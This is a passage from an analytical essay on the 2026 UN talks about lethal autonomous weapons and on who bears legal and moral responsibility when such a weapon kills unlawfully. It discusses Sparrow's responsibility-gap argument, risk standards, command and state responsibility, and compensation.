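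The experts did finish a report, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes several parts of it. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch also says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text. By then 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. This was a majority, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

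The decision therefore fell to the treaty's conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but did not succeed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

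Campaigners have the stronger case in this disagreement, at least by the standard Schippers set in 2018. She wanted enforceable law, and states have agreed only to two more years of talks, which may or may not produce it. Even a binding agreement under the CCW would address only part of her concern. It would not cover police robots like the one in Dallas and, unless its definition were unusually broad, would also leave out the operator with ten seconds to decide. National parliaments could regulate both without waiting for the Geneva talks.

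## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Schippers raises the question of responsibility only in passing. Writing in The Conversation about intelligent machines in general, she remarks that it is unclear who would answer for the harm, but she does not develop this into an argument about war crimes. *Security in the age of killer robots* does not list accountability among its keywords. The theme does appear in *The Routledge Handbook to Rethinking Ethics in International Relations*, which she edited. The part containing her chapter on weapons opens with Heather Johnson's chapter on border technologies, subtitled "Presuming Consent, Obscuring Responsibility".

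Schippers's emphasis on human users points towards an answer, since it leaves humans to hold responsible. Her demand for enforceable legislation assumes that the law can hold them accountable. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that for some autonomous weapons there would be nobody we could fairly blame.

### Sparrow's argument

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who applied it to autonomous machines in 2004, and credits Sparrow with extending it to weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) set out Sparrow's case before replying to it. Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Prosecutors would charge a pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow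 asks whom they should charge when there is no pilot.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing. The designers built the aircraft to learn from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it would do. The commander gave a lawful order, and the aircraft departed from it. Commanders are responsible for what happens when subordinates obey them, but not for every act of disobedience, and Sparrow thinks the aircraft is more like a disobedient subordinate than an artillery shell. Nobody can punish the aircraft itself unless it can suffer, but if it can suffer, its life has moral value and sending it to war instead of a soldier is morally no better. Sparrow concludes that armies may not use weapons that are likely to kill without anyone being responsible.

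The argument applies to a machine that is more than a tool but less than a person. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts for reasons but does not understand enough to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller accept that perhaps no one is fully responsible when young children kill and their parents could not have foreseen it, but they deny that this is true of child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, armed abducted children and is responsible for the killings that followed. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly good enough to pass his test.

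They are right about Kony, but he had already done wrong by arming the children. An officer who launches a well-tested weapon may have done nothing wrong, and is more like a father who lends the car to an adult daughter with a clean licence.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects a different step, the claim that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He thinks superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. This seems correct, since an officer who cannot predict which truck the weapon will hit still decides whether to send a weapon at all. But the officer can be responsible for that decision without being guilty of a crime, since the decision may have been reasonable.

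Sparrow's aircraft also differs from current weapons because it had reasons for what it did. When the software in current weapons fails, it is malfunctioning and can hardly be said to disobey. The Dallas robot is an even simpler case, and commentary published by the Future of Life Institute compares its operator's legal position to that of a sniper pulling a trigger.

### The farmer's lorry

In the valley example, suppose the officer's autonomous weapon misidentifies a farmer's lorry as an ammunition truck and blows it up, killing the farmer and his son. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asks whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would end up in court after such an attack. The answer depends mostly on what each person knew. Perhaps nobody broke the law, because the laws of war require feasible precautions and make some allowance for honest mistakes.

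If the officer knew that the farmer's lorry was the only vehicle on the road and launched the weapon to destroy it, he intended to kill civilians, which is a war crime. The weapon's autonomy does not excuse him, just as a timer would not excuse him if he had used a bomb.

Suppose instead that he had read in a test report that the software confuses canvas-covered lorries with army trucks. He knew it was market day but launched the weapon anyway. He did not want to kill the farmer, but he knowingly took an unjustified risk, which is recklessness. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, of crimes against civilians there.

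In a third version, the warning was in the manual but the officer never opened it. He was negligent, since he did not know of the risk but should have. His own army could punish him for neglecting his duty, but he would probably not be liable under international criminal law. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog describes two options for cases where the law requires an intent that nobody had. States can accept that no individual will be criminally responsible and rely on state responsibility, or they can extend international criminal law to cover negligence, as many countries' own laws already do for homicide.

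The officer's colonel might be liable under command responsibility, which applies to commanders who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The colonel's subordinate is the officer, so if the colonel knew that the officer kept sending the weapon over busy roads against orders, the doctrine could apply in the usual way, provided the officer's conduct was itself a crime. Rethinking SLIC, a website on international criminal law, points out that command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and that a robot cannot form the intent a crime requires. This is a difficulty only if we treat the robot as the subordinate.

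Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility because the decision is divided among the machine, its developers and its operators, so that no single actor is definitively responsible. But dividing a decision doesn't by itself obscure responsibility. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and pilots all contribute to an ordinary air strike, and several people can be guilty of the same crime. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone is slightly at fault. For example, a tester might skip the night trials because of rain, an official might approve the weapon a month early, and an officer might only skim the manual. If the weapon then kills a farmer and his son, all three contributed to the deaths, but none of them did anything that a criminal court would normally call a serious offence. This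 is probably the most realistic form of the accountability gap, and it can occur even if the machine has no mind of its own.

The programmer and the manufacturer are further from the killing. A programmer who deliberately trained the software to attack farm vehicles could be guilty of a serious crime, but one who trained it on too few pictures of lorries made a mistake, perhaps years before the war began. The family might do better to sue the manufacturer under product liability, which in many countries makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. But manufacturers of military equipment often get special protection. In a 1988 case over a Marine Corps helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and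 the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about.

In principle, the state that sent the weapon is the easiest to hold responsible. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. According to the ICRC post, state responsibility does not require intent, but there must still be a breach of the law, such as a failure to take feasible precautions. Bérénice Boutin, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, considers state responsibility relatively underexplored in this debate and examines it for military uses of artificial intelligence in general. That scope is useful because a state can be responsible for an attack whether the software chose the target or an operator approved it in ten seconds.

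The farmer's widow usually cannot bring this claim herself. Her government would have to bring it, and it may have lost the war or need the other state's goodwill. The other state may not accept the jurisdiction of any international court, and its own courts may refuse to hear claims arising from combat.

### Agreeing on the risk in advance

Simpson and Müller think people should settle much of the question of responsibility before anyone launches the weapon. They compare the weapon to a bridge. A public authority decides what the bridge must withstand, for example vehicles of up to five tons and temperatures from minus 20 to 50 degrees. The engineer must build it to that standard, and drivers must obey the weight limit. The driver is to blame if the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck, and the engineer is to blame if it collapses under a four-ton truck because he put too much sand in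 the concrete. But perhaps nobody is to blame if a properly built bridge is destroyed by a flood expected once in 300 years.

Simpson and Müller would divide responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same way. Governments would set the required reliability, engineers would have to achieve it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions for which the weapon was designed. In the valley, the officer would be to blame if the rules allowed the weapon only on roads closed to civilians and he used it on an open one. If everyone had met the standard, no one would be to blame for the farmer's death. Simpson and Müller accept this result, and give the example of a weapon that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants.

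They defend this, which may look like permission to kill a certain number of farmers, by appealing to how a policy distributes risk. They begin with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only about 11 people die, but the policy seems unfair because it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of the others.

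Simpson and Müller also describe a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, so that about ten people die. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer. They think autonomous weapons could be like this, since the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less than they do from a human army. They therefore require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

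These conditions are sensible, but it is hard to show that a weapon meets them. Suppose human crews wrongly destroy six civilian vehicles in every hundred attacks, and the autonomous weapon only two. If the army makes five hundred attacks instead of one hundred because the weapon is cheap and safe to use, it will wrongly destroy ten civilian vehicles instead of six. Trials that measure errors per attack would not show this increase in the total, which is what matters to the people in the valley.

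The errors may also be uneven. If the software mostly misclassifies old canvas-covered lorries, the farmers who drive them could be in more danger than before, even if the average civilian is safer. This is another example of the unfair policy Lenman describes, and Schippers' concern about unequal settings should lead us to look for such harms.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, criticises the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. She disputes that the weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy compared with humans, and that mistakes in targeting will always leave gaps in accountability. These points are connected, because nobody seems responsible for the weapon's mistakes when we think of it as a rival to the soldier, but we can ask what soldiers did wrong if we think of it as something they use.

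The government that sets the standard for licensing an autonomous weapon may also badly want to use it, whereas a drug regulator does not usually sell the drug. Simpson and Müller note that a single bad outcome may not show whether a product is less reliable than it should be. Their example is a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate, and the same is true of a weapon that kills one farmer. An investigator would need the record of many attacks, which the army holds.

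### Better records

Müller has also made the stronger claim that autonomous weapons increase our ability to hold people accountable for war crimes. This claim has some merit, because a weapon can store what its sensors detected, how the software classified it, and what instructions the officer gave. In the valley, such a record could show that the officer dismissed an on-screen warning about canvas-covered lorries. This would be good evidence of recklessness, and better than his recollection a year later.

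But someone outside the army has to see the record. A remotely piloted drone can keep one too, so the advantage does not come from autonomy. The record may also show that the software classified the lorry as military but not why it did so. Oxford Political Review considers this opacity a further cause of the accountability gap. Opacity matters more for judging the engineers than for judging the officer, whose guilt depends on what he knew.

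### Compensation and conviction

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing compensation with conviction. To compensate the farmer's widow, a court or government has to decide who should bear the loss, and it can make a manufacturer or a state pay without finding that any individual did wrong. To convict someone, a court has to find that they did wrong and, normally, that they had a guilty state of mind. Simpson and Müller's argument allows for compensation where nobody is to blame, so it addresses the complaint that victims would get nothing but not the complaint that nobody would go to prison.

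Sometimes nobody should be held responsible. If everyone took proper care, convicting an officer for an accident would be unjust. Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is punished, and some of those cases are worse. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after mistaking an aid worker's car for a threat. Humans made every decision. The Pentagon's review found mistakes but no violation of the law, nobody was punished, and the government offered the family payments. It is hard to blame autonomy for a lack of accountability that already existed without it.

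The Kabul case also shows why payment may not be enough. Heyns, who thinks the right to life requires accountability, would presumably want more. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes a mechanism for imputing accountability when no individual would otherwise be accountable, on the principle that people should be able to demand that other people answer for killings. Ministerial resignation is a rough equivalent in politics. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although an official inquiry later attached no blame to the government for the invasion. A minister could similarly agree in advance to answer publicly for every unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, and to resign if there were too many. But it would be unfair to imprison the minister on the same basis, so this arrangement would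 supplement criminal law rather than replace it.

Criminal law could do more if the rules were clearer. In the Asser Institute's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Bo and Vincent Boulanin ask the expert group in Geneva to spell out the intent, knowledge and behaviour the law requires of users. A rule might require the officer to read the test report, check whether the road was open to civilians, and cancel the attack if he could not find out. Prosecutors could then show which step he had failed to take, and an officer who had taken them all would know he had met his duty.
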